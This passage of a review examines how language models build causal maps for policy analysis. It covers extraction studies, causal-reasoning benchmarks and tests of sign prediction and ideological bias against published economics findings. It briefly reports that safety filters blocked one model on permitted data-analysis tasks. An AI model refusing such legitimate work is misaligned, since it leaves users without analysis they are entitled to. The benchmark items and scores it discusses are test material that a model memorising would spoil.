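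White and Barbrook-Johnson did not test whether the model can tell a causal claim from a mere association, which was the hardest judgement for human coders. They also did not test whether it can recognise two factors that influence each other, or find feedback loops. The guidance can therefore help an analyst list candidate links, but it offers no evidence that the list describes a system. They call the maps preliminary and tell analysts to use them to start further work with stakeholders, not as a final product.

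A later and more formal study, *Using vision-language models to extract network data from images of system maps* (White and Barbrook-Johnson, 2025), tested how well models copy finished maps from pictures. The models left out correct information more often than they added false information, though false information was still common. Copying a diagram is easier than reading a report, so the results of both tasks are worth checking for omissions.

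### How much of a human map a program recovers

*From text to map* (Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) presents the System Dynamics Bot, or SD Bot, and reports how many of the links in the human maps it found. SD Bot was built with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that came before GPT-4o. It lists each causal link with the supporting text and a reason, then looks for factor names with similar meanings and asks the user whether to merge them.

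Next, the program checks the sign of each link. A link from X to Y gets a plus if the text supports "more X means more Y" and "less X means less Y", and a minus if it supports "more X means less Y" and "less X means more Y". An earlier version misread a passage in which a delay makes a product "less attractive" and reduces orders. Because of the words "less" and "reduces", it made the link from attractiveness to orders negative, although more attractive products get more orders. To prevent such mistakes, the researchers made the program refer to the supporting text and its own stated reason when it tests the four statements. Finally, the program checks whether the text implies any loops that the list leaves open.

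The first test used 20 diagrams from textbooks and journal articles on system dynamics, each with the short passage that describes it. The program found 59% of the links on average and 66% of the loops. It did worse on larger diagrams:

| Diagrams | Links in the published diagrams | Links the program found |
|---|---|---|
| The ten smallest (4 to 9 links) | 70 | 43 (61%) |
| The three in between (11 or 12 links) | 34 | 24 (71%) |
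| The seven largest (17 to 23 links) | 141 | 63 (45%) |

The low figures are partly due to the passages themselves. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues found that most of the missing links were not in the text, probably because the writers expected readers to look at the diagram. When a passage described every link, the program often reproduced the diagram almost perfectly. Policy reports also leave out obvious steps, so a map that a department generated from them would have the same gaps.

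The count measures only recall, so it does not penalize a program for adding links of its own, as the SD Bot sometimes did. From a passage on how companies grow, the bot correctly extracted a chain in which delivery delays lead to orders for new capacity and then to more capacity. It also added a direct link from delays to capacity, which created an extra loop. The same kind of duplication inflated the forecast fall in emissions described above.

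The second test was closer to what governments do with consultation responses. Thirty people without training in system dynamics had written about a complex environmental problem, and three modellers had coded each answer into a map, settling their differences by discussion. The program found 56% of the modellers' links on average, and in five answers it found none.

Hosseinichimeh and colleagues also report that the program agreed with the modellers about loops in 83% of the 30 answers. Most of that agreement came from answers with no loops. The modellers found loops in only five answers, and the program missed them in three of those five. It also reported a loop in two answers where the modellers found none.

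The researchers found no sign errors across the 50 texts, whereas GPT-4o made some on the nonsense passages. The check on signs may explain the difference, but the texts were also easier, and links the program missed could not count as sign errors. The longest passage in the first test was 470 words, about one page, so the test doesn't show how well the program would handle a hundred-page report.

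### Counting claims instead of measuring effects

The makers of the Causal Map software tested an AI assistant on a narrower task: finding and labelling the causal claims in stories told by people who had received international development aid. *AI-assisted causal mapping*, published in a research methods journal in December 2025, compares the assistant with human experts. The paper describes the assistant as "untrained" and its results as encouraging.

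Causal Map (2025) announced the finding under the headline "Can we trust AI as a causal mapping assistant?" The company sells causal mapping software, so it gains if the answer is yes. The finding may still be right, but this is a reason to want researchers with no financial stake to repeat the test.

The study was designed to measure the strength of the evidence for a link, not the strength of the link itself. Suppose 30 of 40 farmers say that a training course raised their income. The software can show that 30 people made the claim and let a reader open each story, but it does not show whether incomes rose by 2% or 40%. An analyst who turned 30 out of 40 into a weight of 0.75 would be treating a widely reported effect as a large one.

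This limit suits a language model, which has to find and group claims but not estimate anything. The claims themselves may still be false. For example, aid recipients may credit a project to please their interviewers, and even a perfect count would include those claims.

### Adding the model's map to the experts' map

Instead of asking a machine to reproduce a human map, a team can ask it to extend one. Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, tried this in 2026 on population policy, a field in which governments worry about falling birth rates and ageing populations. They worked in six steps:

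1. The researchers wrote a short account of why birth rates fall and populations age.
2. Experts drew a causal loop diagram in three group sessions and a workshop.
3. GPT-4o drew its own diagram from the written account and the researchers' instructions.
4. The researchers merged the two diagrams.
5. GPT-4o searched a collection of 28 journal articles, six reports, three book chapters and some theses, and suggested changes to the merged diagram, each with a reason and a supporting paragraph.
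6. Specialists in system dynamics, population and public policy reviewed the result.

The researchers asked the model to correct its first diagram, which had unclear factors and arrows and some loops that did not close. They describe the experts' and the model's diagrams as complementary. The experts' diagram centred on policy and local circumstances, and the model's on forces that work similarly across societies, such as education, urbanisation and modernisation.

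Some of this contribution may have come from the researchers, whose prompt already mentioned urbanisation, female education and better healthcare as causes of falling birth rates. To find out what the model adds, a team would have to compare its map with the prompt as well as with the experts' map.

The literature check has a similar weakness. The model that drew part of the map also searched for evidence on it, and a search for supporting evidence is likely to find some. Checking for links that the literature contradicts would be a harder test. Izadbakhsh and colleagues don't report how many links the two maps shared, how many the search removed or how many of the model's links survived the final review.

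The review changed the map. Specialists asked for a chain of four age groups to show that today's births determine the number of potential parents two decades later. This is basic to how populations change, but the map still lacked it after the experts, the model and the literature search had all contributed.

Izadbakhsh and colleagues conclude that people and machine together produced a better map than either could alone. They did not test this, because the reviewers saw only the merged map. They could have tested it by showing the reviewers the human, machine and merged maps without saying which was which.

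### Chains of consequences

*PPCR-IM* (Song and Li, 2026) describes a program that starts from a short description of a policy rather than a document that explains it. The program prompts a language model for the policy's consequences, then for the consequences of each of those, layer by layer, up to a limit the user sets. When two consequences lead to much the same thing, the program merges the results into one node with two causes. The finished map is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), so its chains can branch and rejoin but can't loop back.

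The program then goes through a fixed list of 19 social and economic indicators, such as growth, employment and public debt. For each indicator, it predicts whether the policy would have an effect, in which direction, and through which parts of the chain. A minister could use this to look for side effects on indicators that the press release leaves out.

Song and Li tested their program on 1,027 policies, mostly from the United States, Japan and Europe. For each policy, they recorded which indicators the government had emphasised and asked expert annotators which others the policy would materially affect. They compared the program with two language models, GPT-5.1 and ByteDance's Doubao, which predicted the indicators directly from the policy description.

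| | PPCR-IM | GPT-5.1 | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the government's indicators found | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Share of other relevant indicators found | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The gain on side effects is large and fits the idea that working through the steps brings up consequences that a direct question misses. But both measures are forms of recall, so a program that marked all 19 indicators as affected by every policy would score 1.00 on each. Song and Li don't report how many of the indicators their program marked were considered irrelevant by the experts, so part of the gain could come from marking more indicators.

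The scores also don't measure whether the map's chain of consequences is right or whether it has indicators moving in the right direction. A program could correctly mark employment as affected by a higher minimum wage while giving the wrong direction and an absurd reason. Song and Li acknowledge that some of the consequences were generic or poorly justified, and they present the output as hypotheses for experts to examine. They plan to compare the chains with what happened after past policies.

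### Choosing the map to compare with

These studies checked quite different things, so their results do not add up to a single success rate.

| Study | What the machine worked from | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Giabbanelli and Witkowicz | Several policy documents on two topics | Human maps on the same topics |
| Fu and Barbrook-Johnson | Journal papers on electricity policy | A map from a related exercise with people |
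| White and Barbrook-Johnson | Seven documents, mainly one paper | Their own reading of the list |
| Hosseinichimeh and colleagues | 20 short passages and 30 written answers | Published diagrams and modellers' maps |
| *AI-assisted causal mapping* | Stories from aid recipients | Human experts' coding of causal claims |
| Izadbakhsh and colleagues | A short written account, then a set of sources | Specialists' opinions of the merged map |
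| Song and Li | Short descriptions of 1,027 policies | Indicators chosen by governments and annotators |

In some comparisons, the people and the machine had different information. Participants in a mapping exercise draw on their work experience, while a program that reads journals has only published research. If the two maps differ, the program may have misread the journals, or the journals may lack what the participants know. The studies of the SD Bot and of aid recipients' stories avoid this problem by giving people and machine the same text, although the writers who drew the published diagrams knew more than they put in their passages.

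The human map is also only one of many that people could have drawn. Managers in the Humber could not agree on a single future for farmland, and even the best comparison in this group used one map per text, which three modellers agreed on through discussion. A score of 56% against that map would look much better if the modellers' separate first attempts had matched it only 65% of the time.

The seven studies cover few subjects. Two concern decarbonisation, and Barbrook-Johnson is an author of both. The models tested date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so how often they reversed arrows or missed links is weak evidence of how current models perform.

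Case comparisons are better at revealing kinds of error than at measuring how often they occur. Fu and Barbrook-Johnson noticed that their map followed academic fashion by comparing its overall shape with that of a human-drawn map. An F1 score against the same journal papers would not have shown this, because each link accurately reproduced a published claim.

A department could run a more informative comparison on a subject it has already mapped in a workshop. Two analysts and a current model would separately map the documents the participants used, and the analysts' agreement with each other would set the standard for the model. Anything in the workshop map that all three missed would probably be knowledge that no one had written down.

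## Experiments on causal reasoning in language models

A language model may answer a causal question by recalling a causal fact, working out what follows from a causal structure it has been given, or inferring a structure from data. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, and building a causal map for policy analysis does not depend on all three equally.

| Ability | Example | When a policy map needs it |
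|---|---|---|
| Knowing a causal fact | Wider roads attract traffic | Direct querying, or adding steps that a document leaves out |
| Inferring from a given structure | If a council fixes the number of buses, demand no longer changes it | Predicting a policy's effect, or noticing that a direct link repeats a longer path |
| Discovering structure from data | Deciding from past records whether roads bring cars or cars bring roads | Checking links against evidence |

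The simplest text extraction requires only careful reading. In a fuzzy cognitive map, software calculates how each change spreads along the links. The language model has to infer effects itself only when an analyst asks it what a policy will do and uses its answer instead of running the map.

### Causal knowledge or recitation

Most early tests measured knowledge of facts. A common one used the Tübingen pairs, a collection of paired measurements, such as altitude and temperature, for which the cause is already known. *LMPriors* (2022) reports that a statistical program working from the numbers identified the cause correctly 58.7% of the time, while a language model using its prior knowledge scored 83.5%. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) reached up to 96% with GPT models, according to *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues,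 2024). The GPT models needed only the names of the variables.

In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024), people rated whole causal graphs for accuracy. They rated GPT-4's graphs, which it drew from variable labels alone, slightly above experts' graphs and far above those that algorithms drew from data. This is weaker evidence than the Tübingen scores, because people may rate a graph as accurate when it only looks familiar. But data alone often cannot show the direction of a cause, and statisticians have long relied on people who know the subject to supply it. A model that can do this in seconds is useful regardless of how it learned to.

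Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) replied in *Causal Parrots* that the models were repeating causal claims from their training text. An analyst can learn that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both in many places and working out the relationship. A language model can learn it from an encyclopedia article that states the conclusion. Their argument starts from a theorem that observations cannot settle a causal question without some causal assumptions. A model trained on text can get around this limit because people have written down the assumptions, and often the answers.

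Zečević and colleagues call a model "causal" for a particular question if it gives the right causal answer, even if it is reciting a fact from its training text. Nothing guarantees that the text was right, so a model that learned this way will be correct on some questions and wrong on others. They conjecture that the models succeed by reciting such facts, and the high scores do not refute this.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for a map of a well-studied subject, because most people in a mapping workshop also learned much of what they know by reading. It matters more when a policy is new or depends on local conditions that nobody has written about, because the model may have nothing to recite.

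### Replacing names with symbols

Researchers can separate memory from inference by changing only the variable names in a question. Suppose they tell a model that smoking affects tar deposits, that tar deposits affect cancer, and that the cancer rate is 30% for smokers and 20% for everyone else. They then ask whether smoking raises the chance of cancer. The model could answer "yes" from memory, without using the figures. If the researchers replace smoking, tar deposits and cancer with X1, X2 and X3, the causal links, figures and correct answer stay the same, but the model can no longer rely on what it has read about smoking.

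Kasetty and colleagues ran a similar test using random letters as variable names. They described systems of two or three variables, said that one had been set to a fixed value, and asked which causal relationships still held. Setting a variable removes the arrows pointing into it, just as holding a node fixed does in a fuzzy cognitive map. GPT-4 Turbo was right in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the system, and the older LLaMA-2 in 16% to 69%. The GPT models did about as well with letters as with names from the Tübingen pairs, which is evidence that they were not just reciting memorized facts. However, the maps were very small, and the prompts stated every link.

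*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, June 2026) reports a much larger test of fourteen models, five small and nine larger ones from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families. The questions came from three existing sets. The main one, CLadder, contains about 10,000 questions that a program generated from causal graphs, with answers from a causal inference engine (*Causality for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). CRASS asks what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE asks for the most likely cause or effect of an everyday event.

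| Questions | Small models, original names | Small models, symbols | Large models, original names | Large models, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, effects of an action | 62% | 54% | 64% | 58% |
| CRASS | 75% | 48% | 92% | 62% |
| e-CARE | 68% | 57% | 81% | 63% |

All but one of the large models lost accuracy on CLadder, and the drop was about the same for small and large models. Among the small models, it was largest for subjects with strong common beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of reasoning from structure once the familiar names are removed.

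The CLadder drop is the best evidence for this. CRASS and e-CARE questions have no underlying graph, so the researchers replaced every noun. If "The man left his umbrella at home, so he got wet" becomes "The X1 left his X2 at X3, so he got wet", people would also struggle to say what would have happened if he had not left it there. The larger drops on these two sets therefore partly reflect lost information.

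The symbols also garbled some of the CLadder questions. One asked whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. The program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the new question asked whether "X2 coffee" makes X1 more likely to ring, and the reader had to guess what X2 meant. Yu and Zhou acknowledge the awkward grammar but argue that it cannot explain the pattern, because scores did not fall on questions about observed rates or on a set that already used made-up words. But the small models scored close to 50% on both before the change, which is what guessing would give, so their scores had little room to fall.

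The models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, lost only 3 points on CLadder and about 15 on each of the other sets. However, about a fifth of its answers were unusable. Yu and Zhou limit their conclusion to models answering without examples or special training, and did not test closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Flaws in the test questions

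Newer closed models do very well on CLadder, even with made-up words. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered about 94% of the made-up-word questions correctly when it could reason first, almost the same as for ordinary words. They argue, however, that the questions themselves give away the answers, so the result may not be the reply to *Caliper* that it appears to be.

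CLadder builds each question from templates. Many questions about the effect of an action give the rate of an outcome without the action and then with it. A reader can usually answer them by comparing the two rates and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In another type, two causes share an effect and the question asks whether one cause affects the other. The answer is always no, or yes if the question is worded as "does it not affect", regardless of the numbers.

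To test how well a program could answer the questions from such patterns alone, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision rules. They used only surface features, such as the question's length, which of two percentages was larger and whether certain words appeared. They then tested the same program and the language models on CounterBench, a similar set of questions from other researchers.

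| | CLadder | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, answering at once | 84% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 94% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 95% | 50% |

The researchers also deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph from the questions, and five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers removed numbers so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

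Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely met CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns. Researchers have copied and reused the dataset widely since 2023, but the companies do not publish their training data, so this remains an inference. Familiar names may also help a model guess a missing graph. The CounterBench scores also need careful interpretation, because extra reasoning made almost no difference there, even though it helps these models so much elsewhere. The one-word answer format may be part of the reason.

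These flaws also affect *Caliper*, since its main test uses CLadder. A high score there does not show that a model can reason from causal structure, and a drop after renaming may come partly from disrupting a pattern. Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing a language model with a simple program trained on the same questions, which would be a sensible rule for tests of map-making too.

Training may also improve causal reasoning itself. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained models on simulated systems whose variables had meaningless names. The models then did better on unseen medical questions and on tests built by other researchers. Learning the quirks of one question generator would not easily explain these gains, so low scores may reflect past training more than any fixed limit.

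### When models analyse data

Finding causes in data is harder, because a correct calculation can support the wrong conclusion. Here are invented figures for a drug trial in which doctors mostly gave the drug to younger patients:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 160 of 200 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Older patients | 20 of 50 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
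| All patients | 180 of 250 (72%) | 145 of 250 (58%) |

The drug looks helpful overall but does worse in both age groups. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because younger people recover more often anyway. An analyst who used the totals would wrongly draw a plus link from the drug to recovery instead of a minus link.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built a benchmark called CausalPitfalls from errors like the one in the title. It covers 15 kinds of problem, including samples that leave out certain people and results that do not carry over to another population. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 41% when it answered directly and 43% when it wrote code to analyse the data. On the versions with no hints, it scored 18% directly and 33% with code. GPT-4o graded the answers, and on a sample of them its marks were close to those of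 three doctoral students in statistics.

In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave models data on a drink that they called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name, even when the data showed the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, including when it was harmful. Governments often give schemes encouraging names too, and a model might be more likely to conclude that a scheme improves health if it is called "Healthy Start" than if it has only a code number.

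All of these models are now old. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve much newer ones as agents that could write and run code. Each task had a story, a data table and a question. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unmeasured soil property affects both irrigation and erosion. Some questions could not be answered from the data, and the correct response was to say so.

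Every model recovered the causal structure in the stories almost perfectly. That is the part closest to drawing a map from a text, although the researchers had checked each story against its graph, and few policy reports are so complete. The models differed on the next step, deciding whether the data could reveal the size of an effect. The table gives the share of all-or-nothing questions, including these decisions, that some of them got right:

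| Model | Realistic exam (100 tasks) | Hard exam (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

Safety filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on some tasks in the realistic exam, which lowered its score. GLM 5.3, an open model, scored highest overall on the hard exam because its numerical estimates were better, while GPT-6 Astra came fourth.

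The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could settle a question when they could not. Leban and colleagues found that this usually happened when the story included a factor like the subsidy, which affects erosion only by changing who irrigates. Such a factor can help with some estimates, but it is not enough on its own to estimate the average effect of irrigation on all farms. The models also gave ranges that were too narrow. In three quarters of the cases where the range missed the true value, the estimate at its centre was about right. A model that makes this mistake could give an analyst a well-founded weight but far too much confidence in it.

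### When models choose the experiments

*CausalDS* gave agents the data, whereas *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) made them decide what evidence to collect. In the main part of its benchmark, ACED-Bench, an agent must recommend a fix for a system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has fallen. The agent may first run up to 15 experiments on about 25 controls, and the researchers then test its fix on the hidden model of the system. They assigned the role of each control at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is of little use.

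To pass, an agent had to achieve at least 90% of the possible improvement and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models scored below 4%. The table gives the share of systems that the three leading models fixed, whether or not they explained the cause. The figures for Opus come from a larger set of systems of the same kinds.

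| What makes the problem hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Past data point in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another, and a second cause needs fixing | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Policy problems often look like the last two rows. A town centre may lose shops because of both high rents and poor transport, and a change that helps one group of residents may hurt another. A simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It fixed about half of all the systems, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra, but it also failed when there were two causes.

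The models did much better when the question told them which effect to look for. With some agent designs, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of such questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on a related set of causal questions and decisions but almost never repaired a system. Chen and colleagues warn against treating success in these artificial systems as evidence that a model is ready for policy use. Poor results also call for caution, since real analysts can use subject knowledge, which the random roles were designed to make unreliable.

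The newest models in these experiments are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has released Gemini 4. The exact scores are probably out of date.

### Reporting links and filling gaps

Weak causal inference does little harm when a model only reports what a document says, because the model has to recognise a causal claim and its direction but not work out what would follow from it. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) treats this reading task as separate from predicting the effect of an action. Models also make errors in reading. The survey describes GPT models that reported causes where a text stated none, Qwen models that missed causes the text supported, and much weaker results on long texts in which an event has several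 causes.

Checking the map against the document catches such errors, but it doesn't help with links that the model adds to fill gaps. A familiar middle step, such as the warmer homes between insulation grants and fewer hospital admissions, is fairly safe because many texts describe it. The model has much less to go on if the report instead credits one town's new landlord licensing scheme with the fall in admissions. The link it adds may look just as convincing, but the renaming tests suggest that a model's accuracy can depend on how familiar the subject is.

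The risk is greatest when an analyst asks the model what a policy will do. To answer, the model may have to infer effects through several links, spot a hidden common cause or notice that the policy helps some people and harms others. *CausalDS* and ACED-Bench found weaknesses in all three skills. The benchmarks EconCausal and InterveneBench test similar judgements on real social and economic questions.

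Analysts can use the renaming test to check where links come from. They could replace the names of the main factors in a document with neutral codes, have the model extract the links again and compare the two lists. A link that appears only with the real names may have come from the model's training, or the sentence it was drawn from may be unclear without those names. A person can tell which by reading the sentence.

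## Model predictions compared with published policy findings

Comparing a map with its source document shows only whether the model copied the document correctly. Comparing it with published causal studies can also help show whether its causal links are right, because researchers in those studies measured what happened when something changed. Some ran trials, while others used statistics to imitate a trial, for example by comparing regions that adopted a policy with similar regions that did not.

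Predicting the result of a published policy study is almost the same task as building a causal map by querying a model directly, because both require the model to choose the sign of an effect. To build a map, an analyst might ask a model whether a larger subsidy raises or lowers the number of people who take out insurance. To test the model, a researcher asks the same question about a place where economists have already measured the effect, and withholds the result.

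### How EconCausal works

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this kind in *EconCausal*. They began with working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and kept those that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times, listing its causal findings each time, and the researchers kept the findings it listed in at least two readings. Three other models then scored these findings for quality, and the researchers dropped the weakest 27%. That left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers.

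Each finding names a cause, an effect and a setting (the place, period and people studied). The correct answer is the sign of the paper's main estimate (plus or minus) if that estimate was statistically significant, and "none" if it was not. The answer is "mixed" if the effect differed between groups or between equally important analyses.

The researchers set three tasks:

1. Given the setting, the cause and the effect, predict the answer (1,807 questions).
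2. Do the same, but with the result of a related study from another setting as an example (415 questions).
3. Do the same as in task 2, but with a false sign on the example (1,245 questions). The researchers did not tell the models that they had changed it.

Three economics professors checked 206 of the EconCausal findings and rated the sign of the effect at least mostly right in 98%. They could see the sign they were judging, which makes agreement easier. *CausalVerify* (2026), a separate benchmark whose labels for real papers also came from language models, used a blinded check and found agreement of only 0.29 on the direction of effects, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The EconCausal findings went through more filtering, but some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably errors in the labels.

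In the October 2026 version, Lee and colleagues report results for 19 models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen families. The best scores on the first task were 83.9% on the economics questions, by Gemini 3 Flash, and 83.1% on the finance questions, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 57% on economics, and its scores are almost exactly what a program would get by answering "plus" every time. The best models did much better than this, and 57% is a more useful baseline than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

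### Links where researchers found no effect

Accuracy depended heavily on which answer was correct. These are averages over the 19 models:

| Correct answer | Task 1, economics | Task 1, finance | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Minus | 66% | 65% | 73% |
| Mixed | 14% | 25% | 49% |
| None | 18% | 10% | 24% |

Averaged over all the tasks, the models recognised only 19.16% of the cases in which researchers had found no significant effect. The small models lower this average, and Lee and colleagues do not report the figure for each model. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 84% on the economics questions but an F1 of 0.61 averaged over the four answers, so it was also much weaker on the rarer answers.

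In a map, this weakness would produce too many links. Suppose a team asks about 100 possible links, of which 60 exist and 40 do not. A model gives 45 of the 60 real links the correct sign and the other 15 the wrong sign, and it rejects only 8 of the 40 that do not exist. The map then has 92 links, and fewer than half are right.

Tests based on psychology experiments have given similar results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work in which researchers repeated dozens of published experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but it often gave larger effects than people did and significant results where the original researchers had found none.

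The 40 missing links in the example would be less of a problem in a real map than the calculation implies. Economists thought every pair in EconCausal was worth testing, so the "none" cases are plausible links that studies did not find. A model would have little trouble rejecting an implausible link, such as one from bus fares to birth rates. The risk is in plausible links, such as one from a job training scheme to wages, which reviewers are also least likely to question.

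"Mixed" answers are hard to map because each link has only one sign. To show that a rent cap helps existing tenants and harms new ones, the analyst has to split the outcome into two nodes. If a model answers only "plus" or "minus", the analyst can't tell from the answer that the split is needed.

### Carrying a sign from one setting to another

Policy teams often use evidence from other countries. One EconCausal question gives the example of a field experiment in Jiangxi province, China, where higher subsidies led more people to take out insurance. The model must then predict the effect of higher subsidies on an American insurance exchange.

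The example and the target had the same answer in 291 of the 415 pairs, so a program that copied the example's sign would score 70.12%. The 19 models averaged 74.75%, less than five points higher.

To find out what the example contributes, the researchers also asked the questions without it, and with an unrelated finding in its place:

| What the model received | Accuracy when the two studies agree (291 pairs) | Accuracy when they differ (124 pairs) |
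|---|---|---|
| The target setting only | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| An unrelated finding as well | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The related finding as well | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The related study helped the models' predictions when its sign also held in the target setting and hurt them when it did not. When the signs differed, the models copied the study's sign in 44% of cases, as often as they gave the right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on these pairs, far above the average, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.1%.

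The false signs in the third task had a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues changed only the sign shown in the example, the models changed their prediction for the target in almost half the cases. More reasoning did not reliably help. When the researchers raised GPT-5's reasoning setting above low, or switched on reasoning in Claude Haiku, accuracy on the third task fell by an average of 9.7 points and agreement with the false signs rose by the same amount.

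Even a correct answer could come with a misleading explanation. In one question, the researchers falsified a study so that it seemed to show government spending reducing output. GPT-5.2 still predicted correctly that spending would raise output in the target setting, but it attributed the negative effect, which the study had never found, to the monetary policy of the time.

A team drawing a causal map for its own country can apply this result by asking the model for the sign of each link before showing it any foreign study, then asking again with the study. A person should check any sign that changes, because the new answer may reflect a real lesson from the study or simply copy its finding.

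Economists also found these questions hard. Three of them answered ten questions for each task, with the same information as the models. On the second task they got 70.0% right, against 68.9% for the twelve closed models (those without downloadable weights) on the same questions. They did better than the models where the signs differed (47.2% against 36.3%), but worse on the first task and on the third (23.3% against 50.3%). With so few questions, a couple of answers could change which group did better. The economists' low score on the third task is understandable, since the evidence given in that task is false and anyone who trusts it will do badly.

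### How far a published sign can be trusted

A published sign is better evidence than a line in a policy report, but it can be wrong, and "none" is the least certain answer. Suppose a training scheme raises employment by two percentage points. A small trial might estimate the gain at two points, with a confidence interval from −1 to +5. That result is not significant, so the correct answer in EconCausal would be "none", although a plus link would be closer to the truth. Some of the extra links that the models drew may therefore be real.

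Journals may also prefer significant results, which would leave too few "none" findings in the literature and in the test. In a summary for the World Bank, the economist Eva Vivalt reports surprisingly little sign of this bias in her collection of impact evaluations, especially among randomised trials. She found more in non-randomised studies, and EconCausal includes many of these. If the bias exists, models trained on the same literature would predict effects too often, and the test would understate the problem because it contains too few "none" findings to reveal it.

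The 19% average is therefore not the share of absent links that a model would leave out of a real map. Still, there is good evidence for the weaker conclusion that models tend to predict an effect. A team that gives a link a weight of 0 should also note whether researchers have tested that link.

Differences between settings also need careful interpretation, because only 50 of the 124 pairs with different answers are clear reversals, where one study found a plus and the other a minus. In the rest, at least one answer was "none" or "mixed", and some of those differences may be due to chance. The matches are also imperfect. When three economists checked ten candidate pairs, the majority agreed with the language model's decision to include or exclude the pair in eight cases. Stricter matching left fewer pairs, but the models still did much worse when the signs differed. In the 50 clear reversals,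 showing the models the related study lowered accuracy by 17 points, more than in the other pairs.

People had trouble applying findings from one setting to another long before language models. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected results from evaluations of development programmes and found that effects varied a great deal. Collins, in *Generalisability*, reports that in Vivalt's data one study correctly predicts the sign of a similar study's effect 61% of the time. Vivalt also found smaller effects when governments ran the programmes than when academics or charities did. A ministry that relies on a charity's result may therefore overestimate the effect, even if it gets the sign right.

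### Economic questions with a political side

Many links in a policy map are politically contested. An economist who favours government intervention might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while one who favours free markets might expect it to reduce hiring. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, April 2026), by the team behind EconCausal, uses EconCausal's findings to test whether models lean to one side. The researchers asked four language models which sign each side would expect for every finding, without showing them the result. The two sides' expected signs differed for 1,056 findings, about one in ten. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications and accepted at least 93% of them.

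In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched one side's expectation, the interventionist side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. The researchers compared 20 models' accuracy on the two groups. The last column shows how far their errors leaned towards one side. A value of +10 means that, out of every 100 errors, ten more favoured the interventionist side than the market side.

| Model | Correct when the interventionist side was right | Correct when the market side was right | Lean of errors |
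|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +12.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −10.2 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the interventionist side was right. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average accuracy gap was 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones. It was largest in healthcare (20 points) and welfare (15 points) and almost absent in trade (1 point).

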